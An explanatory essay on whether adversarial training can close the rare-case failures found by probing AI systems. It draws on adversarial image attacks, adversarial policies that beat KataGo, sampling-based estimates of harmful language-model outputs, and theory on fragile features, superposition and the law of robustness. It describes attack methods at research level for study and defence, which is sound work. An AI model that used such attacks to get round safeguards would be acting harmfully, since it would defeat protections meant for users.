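# Can training close the rare-case failures that adversarial probing finds in AI systems?

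## What rare-case failures are and how they are found

An AI system can perform very well on average and still fail badly on particular kinds of input. For example, KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. A novice at Go then beat the second program.

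A rare-case gap is a kind of input that is rare or absent in training and on which a system fails despite high average performance. People and programs find these gaps by adversarial probing, a deliberate search for inputs on which the system fails. Developers can then train the system further on the inputs they find. Researchers disagree about whether this removes the weakness or only the examples already found, and the answer depends a good deal on what "fail" and "remove" mean.

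### Average case and worst case

A system's training distribution is the range of inputs it learns from and how often each occurs. Many such distributions have a long tail, made up of many kinds of input that are each very rare but together account for a noticeable share of all cases. For a driving system, most of the distribution is ordinary traffic, and the tail includes overturned lorries, loose horses and thousands of other scenes. A given driver may never meet a particular scene from the tail, but a large fleet of cars will keep meeting such scenes.

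Average-case performance is how well a system does on inputs drawn at random from its usual range, and worst-case robustness is how well it does on the inputs an opponent would choose. The two can differ greatly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits, and it got 99.2% of the test images right. When they altered the test images with a simple one-step attack, accuracy fell to 6.4%. The attack shifts the brightness of each pixel, here by up to 30% of the full range, in whichever direction raises the network's error.

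A worst case means little without stated limits on the opponent. A threat model states these limits, covering what the opponent may change, what it may see and what resources it may use. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and failing to recognize the original picture is then not a flaw in the classifier. In the Go experiments, the opponent could play only legal moves. It could query KataGo's network on any board position but could not read the network's internal weights, and KataGo stayed fixed throughout. For image classifiers, a typical limit is a change of at most 8 steps out of 255 in each pixel (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*). For language models, researchers almost always leave the input unlimited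 because any text might draw out a forbidden answer, and this makes defences hard to compare.

An adaptive attack is designed or trained to beat the specific defence being tested. Without one, a defence can look strong merely because the test attacks weren't made with it in mind. Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness.

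### The two training objectives

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ of a network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, D is the training distribution, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The objective is to minimise the expected loss over D, though in practice developers minimise the average over a finite sample from it. Each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency, so a kind that appears once in a million examples gets a weight of one in a million.

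The adversarial objective of Mądry and colleagues puts an opponent inside the expectation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

S(x) is the set of versions of the input x that the threat model lets the opponent produce, and x′ is one such version. The second objective is to minimise the expected value of the worst loss that any allowed change can produce. The opponent picks the worst change to each input, but the inputs still come from D at their usual frequencies. The objective therefore protects the neighbourhoods of common inputs, and a rare input outside all those neighbourhoods keeps its tiny weight.

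Adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs found by attacking it, is the practical way to pursue the second objective. The developer takes a batch of training inputs and attacks the current network with them. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the allowed set, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and bring any change that falls outside the set back into it. They repeat these changes 40 times for the digits and 7 times for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They then update θ so that the network gives the correct answers for the original images when shown the altered ones. The updated network has different weak points, so the next round needs a new attack. Other fields use the same loop of attack and update with different attacks, such as a program that plays Go against the victim or a group of people who try to talk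 a chatbot out of its rules.

On CIFAR10 the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under the strongest attack in the test, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. The protection was therefore partial, and it reduced average-case performance somewhat. These figures date from 2017, but eight years later Rando and colleagues still called robustness to small changes of this kind largely unsolved.

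The loop also only approximates the formula, because nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The developer trains against the strongest attack available, and a stronger one may exist. The choice of attack matters a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against the one-step attack and allowed the attack to make large changes, the network overfitted to the images it produced. The network had no resistance to the multi-step attack and also did poorly on unaltered images.

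### Why random testing misses what search finds

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. Ten thousand random tests are far too few to find such failures reliably, because the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. Once deployed, the system will fail about 100 times in 100 million uses.

A run of tests with no failures does put an upper bound on the failure rate. Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the evidence on them, gives the standard rule of three: if an event never occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the failure rate p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to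 −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. So 10,000 clean tests bound the rate at 3 in 10,000, which could still mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Bounding it at one in a million takes 3 million clean tests.

For physical systems, the amount of testing needed quickly becomes impractical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car maker for whom one accident that is the car's fault outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The maker would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth releasing. The rule of three puts the figure at 300 million.

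The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To forecast risk across more queries than they test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even when it usually does not, and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. In 86% of their misuse forecasts, they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten. The paper states that the method assumes test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that an opponent who adapts to the model deliberately violates.

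Search finds rare failures in fewer tests by choosing which cases to run. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. In the median case, the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after about 300,000 episodes of training. Random testing for another 300,000 episodes would still have had a more than 5% chance of missing every fall. They therefore trained a second network to predict, from the starting posture, how likely the agent was to fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so they used records of earlier versions that fell more often. The search then drew a batch of random postures, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell, which took a median of 33 episodes. This used 6 minutes of computer time, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Even counting the 70 minutes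 spent training the predictor, the search was 61 times faster.

This works only if the earlier versions fell for related reasons, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. If the finished agent falls in some quite new way, the predictor may steer the search away from it, and a search that finds no failures is then poor evidence of safety.

Failures can also be rare because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model can refuse the same request thousands of times and give a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any trick in the wording. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in a single try. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most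 resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

An automated judge scored these answers, and with so many tries per request, even rare mistakes by the judge can change the count. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having failed even if every answer were safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers, but the exact percentages may still be somewhat off.

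### Where the input comes from, and what goes wrong

Natural rare cases occur in ordinary use. The humanoid's falls are an example, because Uesato and colleagues searched only starting postures from the agent's training distribution. Altered inputs are ordinary inputs that an opponent has changed, as with the handwritten digits. With unusual strategies, the opponent does not tamper with the input. KataGo's opponent used legal moves to steer the game into positions that, according to Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, rarely occur in games between humans.

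When a rare case arises naturally, the expected number of failures is the failure rate in ordinary use times the number of uses, so halving the rate halves the harm. When there is an opponent, the rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often the system will fail. For example, someone who knows a reliable way to beat a Go program can use it in every game, even if other players rarely stumble on it.

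Rare-case failures also differ in what the system gets wrong. In a failure of competence, the system attempts a task and does it badly, such as misreading the digit or losing the game. In a failure of a safeguard, the system does something its developer trained it to refuse, and it may do it well. Developers can crudely remedy safeguard failures by making the model refuse everything, but there is no comparable remedy for a Go program's failures. Rando and colleagues call a model that refuses everything safe but useless, so any fair test of a safeguard has to check that the model still helps with legitimate requests.

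It is debatable whether safeguards or classifiers are the harder problem. Rando and colleagues report the view that safeguards may be conceptually simpler, since the model only has to avoid a behaviour whatever the context, whereas a classifier has to give each of its possible answers in the right context. They are more pessimistic themselves, because a wrong label on an image is easy to recognise, but a harmful answer has no formal definition, and people without expert knowledge often cannot tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Experiments on games and images are therefore only indirect evidence about safeguards in chatbots, and vice versa.

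### Four senses of "closed"

Somebody who claims that training has closed a gap may mean any of four things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

A gap is *closed for known cases* when the system no longer fails on the particular inputs that earlier probing found. This is easy to check by running those inputs again, but it is a weak standard because the system may still fail on others. Uesato and colleagues restarted their humanoids from the postures that had led to falls during training. One of the five agents survived all of them but still fell from other postures.

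A gap is *closed for the class* when the system also handles variants it has not encountered. Success on known cases does not establish this. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding attack examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Showing that a gap is closed for the class requires testing with fresh attacks, preferably adaptive ones, and defining which attacks belong to the class. The boundary is clear for a class such as "any change of up to 8 steps per pixel", but not for "any variant of this trick".

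A gap is *closed at a price* when failures still exist but finding one takes more than a stated amount of money, computation or skilled labour. Mądry and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand an opponent with limited computing power. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo take too many resources to be practical, although their retrained adversary got past the first such defence. Anyone claiming that a gap is closed in this sense needs to state the amount, and probably a date, since attacks tend to require fewer resources over time.

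A gap is *closed entirely* when no failure exists within the threat model. Under the adversarial objective, this means the worst loss is small for every input, so no allowed change fools the network. Showing this requires the true maximum loss, not merely the best attack so far. Testing cannot establish this, however many tests are run, because the 3/n bound on the failure rate never reaches zero, so a proof is needed. For Go, Wang and colleagues assumed from the start that KataGo had weak spots, because the game is too complex for perfect play to be computed. They did not know how hard those weak spots would be to find.

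## The case that the failures come from how systems are trained

The case for a fundamental limitation is that the training process that left one rare-case failure also left many others, and that more training of the same kind, on the examples that probing finds, will continue to leave such failures. The argument has four premises. Average loss gives rare cases almost no weight. The training data do not determine how a system behaves on inputs unlike them. Training favours features that predict well but break easily. And gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train nearly all neural networks, can produce a fragile network even where a robust one exists. Each premise faces a serious objection, and a critic can reject one while accepting the others.

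### Rare cases carry almost no weight

Suppose a network's loss is 10 on a region of inputs with a total probability of 1 in 1,000,000. For a classifier with the usual logarithmic loss, this means giving the right answer a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. Yet the region adds only 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001 to the average loss. A different adjustment that lowered the loss by 0.001 on a tenth of all inputs would reduce the average by 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, ten times as much as completely fixing the rare region. A barely noticeable improvement in common cases can therefore lower the average loss more than fixing a disastrous failure in a rare one.

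The actual weight may be zero, since developers train on a finite sample. A sample of a million inputs has a 37% chance of containing no example from this region.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which high average accuracy hid errors. A network was trained to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. Its boundary between them could only be an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one axis for each dimension. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet most of the axes had the wrong length and ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so some points on each sphere had to be on the wrong side of the boundary. A random point on such a sphere is spread over all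 the axes, so the errors in the separate axes tend to cancel, and finding the points where they don't takes a search.

A large enough network can learn both common and rare cases if its loss on the common ones can fall close to zero, because the rare cases then make up most of the remaining loss. In language, the loss on common text cannot fall that far, because the next word is partly unpredictable however good the model is. Small improvements on common text also remain possible for as long as training goes on.

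A developer can also give examples from the rare region more weight in training. Counting each one 1,000 times raises the region's contribution from 0.00001 to 0.01, well above the competing 0.0001. But the developer has to know that the region exists. Methods that automatically put more weight on high-loss examples do not avoid this problem, because they still need at least one example from the region in the data. So the first premise is strong for undiscovered gaps but fairly weak for known ones.

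### The data leave behaviour elsewhere open

When two cues always agree in the training data, a model that uses either cue, or any mixture of the two, gets the same score. These models give different answers only on inputs where the cues disagree. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on new data from the training distribution. If these models behave differently on other data, nothing in the process selects the better ones.

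To measure this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting parameters. On ordinary test photographs they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, two copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with about 25% of ordinary test images of the same kinds of object.

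Other systems showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on that task. But the correlation between the gender a model associated with each profession and the real share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

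If many models are equally accurate but some behave better on unusual inputs, a developer can pick one of the better ones, provided there is a test for the behaviour in question. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that better behaviour need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. A developer who thinks of pixelation can test for it, but nobody can design a test for a failure they haven't imagined, so the choice among equally accurate models is arbitrary with respect to that failure.

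Another objection, that random differences between copies explain only a small part of the failures, seems harder to answer. A copy of ResNet-50 two standard deviations above the average would still get only about 24.5% of the pixelated images right, against 75.9% of the ordinary ones. Heavy pixelation destroys information, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but a larger model first trained on a much bigger image collection reached 55.5% on the same test. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 must therefore share some weakness, and underspecification alone does not explain why they share it.

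### Predictive but fragile features

One candidate for the shared weakness is the kind of feature that networks learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat a feature f as any number that can be computed from an input x, and let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, which means that for some ρ > 0

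$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ \geq\ \rho$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives even the worst x′ in S(x), the set of versions of x that the threat model allows, so that for some γ > 0

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{x'\in S(x)} y\cdot f(x')\right]\ \geq\ \gamma$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an opponent can make it misleading by changing the input slightly. Ordinary training takes into account only how well a feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs. If a faint pattern of pixels predicts "cat" as well as a pair of ears does, training treats the two as equally useful, even though an opponent can reverse the faint pattern without anyone noticing.

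Ilyas and colleagues took each image in CIFAR10, picked one of the ten classes at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave the image the new label. To a person, the pictures look almost unchanged but have the wrong labels, such as a dog labeled "ship". The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on the original images with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

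The network can only have learned this from the slight alterations, since the visible content had no relation to the labels. In a harsher version, the new label depended on the old one, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible content would then mislabel the test images, but the trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They used an adversarially trained network to produce a version of the training images that kept, as far as possible, only the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on these images, with no attacks included, produced a new network that resisted attacks on the original test images fairly well. They conclude that the weakness comes from fragile features in the data and an objective that does not distinguish them from robust ones, rather than from one type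 of network or one training method.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, accepts that these features carry real information about the world and are not quirks that a network has memorised. It also reports that people shown adversarial images and a choice of labels could guess the computer's label well above chance for most of the images, so the features may be at least partly visible to people.

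Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features are not the only possible cause. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not exploit these features, and Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from robust features that leaked into the alterations. Leakage cannot easily explain the result of the harsher version, because leaked robust features would lower the score there.

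Adversarial training penalizes a model for relying on fragile features, but only under the kinds of changes that the developer has specified. The more important objection, that adversarial training already addresses the problem, therefore holds only for those changes. When the changes are small alterations to pixels, the developer can assume that the image keeps its label. An unusual strategy in a game or a new way of asking for forbidden information is not a small change to a known input, and no comparable rule gives the right answer. The experiments also test only small changes to images.

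### The superposition account

A rival explanation is based on how networks store features. A layer with n neurons could store only n features if their directions all had to be at right angles to each other. Networks can store many more, which is called superposition, because most features are absent from most inputs. But when directions are not at right angles, activating one feature slightly activates others, which is called interference. On normal inputs only a few features are active at once, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses the small errors.

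An attacker can make the small errors add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to the target, but together they add 0.5, which may be enough to pass the threshold. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They also explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues differently, arguing that a network can learn from the slight alterations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features.

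Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that had to squeeze 100 features through 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so each affected the other in these networks. In ResNet18, a small image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a real network. They trained another network, a sparse autoencoder, to break ResNet18's internal activity into separate features. It did this more accurately for versions of ResNet18 with more adversarial training, a sign that these versions had less superposition. This measure is indirect, and the experiment cannot establish how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

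*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two explanations. In similar toy networks, adversarial training made the network drop some features altogether, which left fewer to pack in. Elimadi then built a data set with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested.

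That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks can overwhelm any weak feature. A weak feature in this data set never exceeds 0.2, while the settings let the attacker change an input by roughly 1 or more in total. Weak features are therefore of little use to a network under such attacks. The experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not whether real networks work this way.

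The accounts suggest different remedies. If fragile features in the data are the cause, a developer has to change the data or the objective. If superposition is the cause, a network with more capacity might need less of it. Gorton and Lewis are more pessimistic, concluding that the trade-off would be unavoidable if superposition is the main cause. Superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, and a robust network would have to give up that advantage.

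### Gradient descent can miss a robust network

When a network has more parameters than it needs, many different settings fit the training data, and gradient descent tends to arrive at some of them rather than others. Theorists call this its implicit bias. The bias is usually beneficial, because it helps explain why large networks do well on new inputs instead of just memorising old ones. But Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the same bias can produce fragile networks.

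Their proof concerns two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. Each input is a vector of d numbers with length √d, and any two inputs are nearly at right angles. They first construct a robust network by giving each training example a neuron that responds to it alone. To change any of this network's answers, an input must be moved a distance proportional to √d. No network could do much better, because the inputs themselves are only about that far apart.

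They then show that gradient descent ends somewhere else. In the long run it approaches networks that meet the conditions for solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\geq 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

where N is the network's output. In words, it looks for small parameters that still get every example right by a fixed margin. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network that meets these conditions is fragile. One small change, added to the examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other, flips the answer on every example in the training set. With about as many examples as dimensions and almost exact right angles, the size of this change stays bounded while √d grows without limit.

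In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study data that fall into k clusters, with several clusters in each of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other, and each is a distance √d from the origin, where d is the number of dimensions. They prove that gradient descent gives each neuron roughly the average of the cluster centres instead of assigning different clusters to different neurons. A simplified calculation shows why averaging makes a neuron's response easier to remove. If a neuron's weights are the sum of all k centres, its response at any one centre is d, and the weights have length √(kd). Moving the input a distance δ directly against the weights lowers the response by δ√(kd), so a change of length √(d/k) reduces it to zero. A neuron with only one centre as its weights needs a change of length √d. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, the averaging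 neuron needs a change of length 10, and the single-centre neuron needs a change of length 100.

The fragility result of Vardi and colleagues holds for any number of neurons, so using a bigger network doesn't avoid it. But the result applies only when the data set has fewer examples than the inputs have dimensions, and it covers only attacks on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits for data in clusters. The network it studies classifies new inputs well, yet a small change to those inputs still flips its answers, however large the network and the data set. This result assumes that the clusters are few enough relative to the number of dimensions and nearly at right angles to each other.

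The better objection is that fairly modest changes to the training avoid the problem. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) studies a similar setting and removes the fragility by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Li and colleagues keep the standard activation function but train the network on finer labels, which name each example's cluster as well as its class. They prove that gradient descent then learns the clusters separately, and that the resulting two-class network is as robust as the setting allows, up to a constant factor. Finer labels also increased robustness in their experiments on real images. So the fragility comes from a combination of network, labels and training method. Defenders of the premise can answer that developers rarely know the right finer labels for a real task, but that is a weaker claim than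 their original one.

These proofs all cover networks with two layers and two classes, while a language model has dozens of layers and chooses among many thousands of possible next words. The implicit-bias results in Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues describe where training ends up if it continues indefinitely, in infinitely small steps, until the loss vanishes, and language model training never reaches that point. The attacks are small numerical changes, which have no exact equivalent in text. Vardi and colleagues did find in experiments that their single change still flips almost all answers when the data set is much larger than the theorem allows. But the proofs establish only that gradient descent can fail to find a robust network even when one exists, not how often it does so in practice.

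### Three strengths of "fundamental"

People who call the limitation fundamental may be making one of three claims. The weakest is that the current training objective is at fault, and the same networks would do better if developers trained them for something other than low average loss. A stronger claim is that deep learning itself is at fault, so no way of training neural networks would be enough. The strongest is that any learner must have such gaps.

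The first premise mainly supports the modest claim, because a different objective would weight cases differently. Its point about finite samples applies more broadly, since no objective can put weight on a case that is missing from the data. But the spheres experiment shows why a learner need not fail on such cases. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks, a person would not need a million examples to notice that every point is at a distance of exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. Someone who has noticed that rule can classify every point correctly, including those the network gets wrong.

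Underspecification also affects anything that learns from limited data, because the data alone do not determine how the learner will handle every case. The rest depends on the learner's built-in assumptions. Bad assumptions leave gaps that good ones might avoid, so underspecification does not show that all learners must have these failures.

The evidence on fragile features also points to the objective and the data, which Ilyas and colleagues identify as the cause. The superposition account gives a more fundamental cause, the way neural networks store information, and so lends some support to the claim about deep learning. But Gorton and Lewis describe a trade-off, and a developer willing to accept a larger or less capable network could still choose robustness. The proofs about gradient descent support the claim about deep learning less than they might seem to, because the remedies, a new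 activation function or finer labels, are themselves forms of deep learning.

The four premises make a good case against the current training objective, at least for gaps that nobody has found yet, and a patchy case against deep learning as a whole. None of them shows that every possible learner must fail. Proving that would require impossibility theorems, which start from quite different assumptions.

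### Who holds the view

In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) criticizes deep learning in response to the news that a strong amateur had beaten a leading Go program with a strategy that another program had discovered. He concludes that, however much data such systems train on, "we can never be sure" that they can extend what they know to new circumstances. This claim is about what observers can know, so it would be true even of a system that had no gaps. Marcus supports it with driverless cars and chatbots as well as Go, but the only mechanism he offers is a suspicion that these systems rely on massive data without real depth.

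The programmer Bram Cohen does offer a mechanism in *The weakness of AI Go programs*. He explains that a Go program has a network that quickly evaluates positions and a separate search that works through possible moves. A human player can work out a local fight and then revise their judgement of the whole board. The program cannot feed such results back into its network's evaluation, so it can overlook a large group of stones in danger because the position looks good. This is close to the third premise, if "looks good" is the feature that nearly always predicts well. Cohen calls the failures "systemic limitations" of how current programs operate. He allows that developers might adjust the programs enough to stop the human exploits, and he expects a better type of AI to combine instinct and logic, so his claim is about a particular design.

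Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, goes further than Cohen. In a 2018 comment that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes, he predicts that gradient descent will keep producing "weird squiggles", inputs that look normal but get the wrong label, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power will remove them. But he also writes that he would recommend giving $1 billion to Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on the problem, if Goodfellow could use it productively. He apparently doubts that a solution will come in time but does not rule one out.

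Marcus also quotes Stuart Russell and Adam Gleave, who worked together on the Go attack, but their remarks are more restrained than the conclusion he drew from it. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". He was criticizing how people judge AI, which leaves open whether better training could close the gaps. Gleave wrote to Marcus that a hand-made board position had convinced his team that KataGo had major blind spots, and that finding an attack afterwards "wasn't that hard". He was talking about one program, and his team thinks enough adversarial training might make it impractical to exploit.

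## The cases that scale, new methods or cost will deal with them

People who expect developers to deal with rare-case failures differ on how. Some think today's networks are too small to be robust. Others blame the training data and expect automated search to supply the missing cases. Still others assume failures will remain, and want finding one to cost more than an attacker will pay. These views are compatible, and OpenAI has argued for both automated search and higher costs.

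### The law of robustness

The theoretical case for size rests on Bubeck and Sellke's (2021) proof, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, that a network needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than just to fit it. Fitting n points generally takes about n parameters. For example, a straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height, and can pass through any two points (Quanta Magazine, *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better*). Fitting n points smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of each input.

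The measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), which is the largest change in the output of a function f per unit of change in its input. If it is high, there is at least one place where a small change to the input moves the output a lot. For a model f with p parameters and n training examples, the theorem is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2\leq\sigma^2-\epsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

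Here σ² is the noise, the variation in the labels that nobody could predict from the inputs, and ε is how far the training error falls below it. ≳ means "at least, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors". A model whose training error is below the noise must have partly memorised its examples, and memorising many examples with few parameters forces the function to be steep somewhere.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. A single function with Lipschitz constant L can therefore hardly be +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and its chance of matching all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent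 roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). That chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the square root in the theorem.

The handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues used include 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Ignoring constants, a network with 60,000 parameters, one per image, has a Lipschitz constant of at least √(60,000 × 784 / 60,000) = 28. If typical images are about 1 apart, a change of 1/28, less than 4% of that distance, could move the output from +1 to 0 at the steepest place. The bound falls to about 8.9 with ten times as many parameters, and to 1 with 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million.

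The bound applies only to the steepest place. Bubeck (2021), announcing the result, pointed out that no such law holds for average steepness. A network that is too small can therefore be nearly flat almost everywhere and still have a few very steep spots. A system with good average-case performance and poor worst-case robustness would look like this.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with a smaller "effective" dimension. For the digits they use values between 15 and 150, which puts the requirement at roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The predicted range is above the size at which accuracy jumped, but it includes the size at which accuracy reached 95%. The old rule of one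 parameter per example gives 60,000, which is below both.

For ImageNet, they count 14 million images and guess an effective dimension of about 2,000, a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 numbers that describe each image. Multiplying 14 million by 2,000 gives 28 billion parameters, which they widen to a range of 10 to 100 billion. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck used the top of the range when announcing the result, saying that at least 100 billion parameters would be needed to "possibly attain" good robustness.

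Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative", and its result depends heavily on the effective dimension chosen. They cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. At that value, a network needs only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. They give a reason to expect a higher effective dimension, since data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but they don't say how to calculate how much higher. So although the formula is rigorous, its prediction for real photographs could be wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

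### Whether Go programs are too small

Gwern Branwen, a writer who has long argued that scale drives progress in AI, applied the estimate to Go. He puts programs like KataGo at about 0.1 billion parameters. If Go is about as hard as ImageNet, and ImageNet needs 100 billion, these programs may be about a thousand times too small to be free of most such weaknesses. On this view, we should expect attacks like the one Wang and colleagues found against KataGo, and no defence would have helped much at that size.

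The factor of a thousand is at least as uncertain as the ImageNet figure it is based on. With an effective dimension of 40, the same reasoning implies that KataGo is only about six times too small. Applying the ImageNet result to Go is also a guess, because the theorem depends on the number of training examples and their effective dimension, and Branwen estimates neither for Go.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Branwen explains why he thinks defences keep failing. A network separates its classes with boundaries made of many straight pieces, while the true boundaries are curved. Where the two differ, an attacker can push an input across the network's boundary. Adversarial training moves some of the pieces, but a network with too few of them will still differ from the true boundary somewhere else. This is Branwen's own interpretation of the theorem, which covers any smoothly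 parametrised model, whether or not its boundaries are straight.

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives a minimum size for a network that fits its training data smoothly, but it doesn't show that a network of that size will work well on new inputs. They also show that about nd parameters are sufficient for a smooth fit to exist, but the function they use as proof is useless in practice. It has a small bump around each training example, as high as the correct label, and is zero everywhere else. It therefore fits all the training data smoothly but returns zero for nearly every new input.

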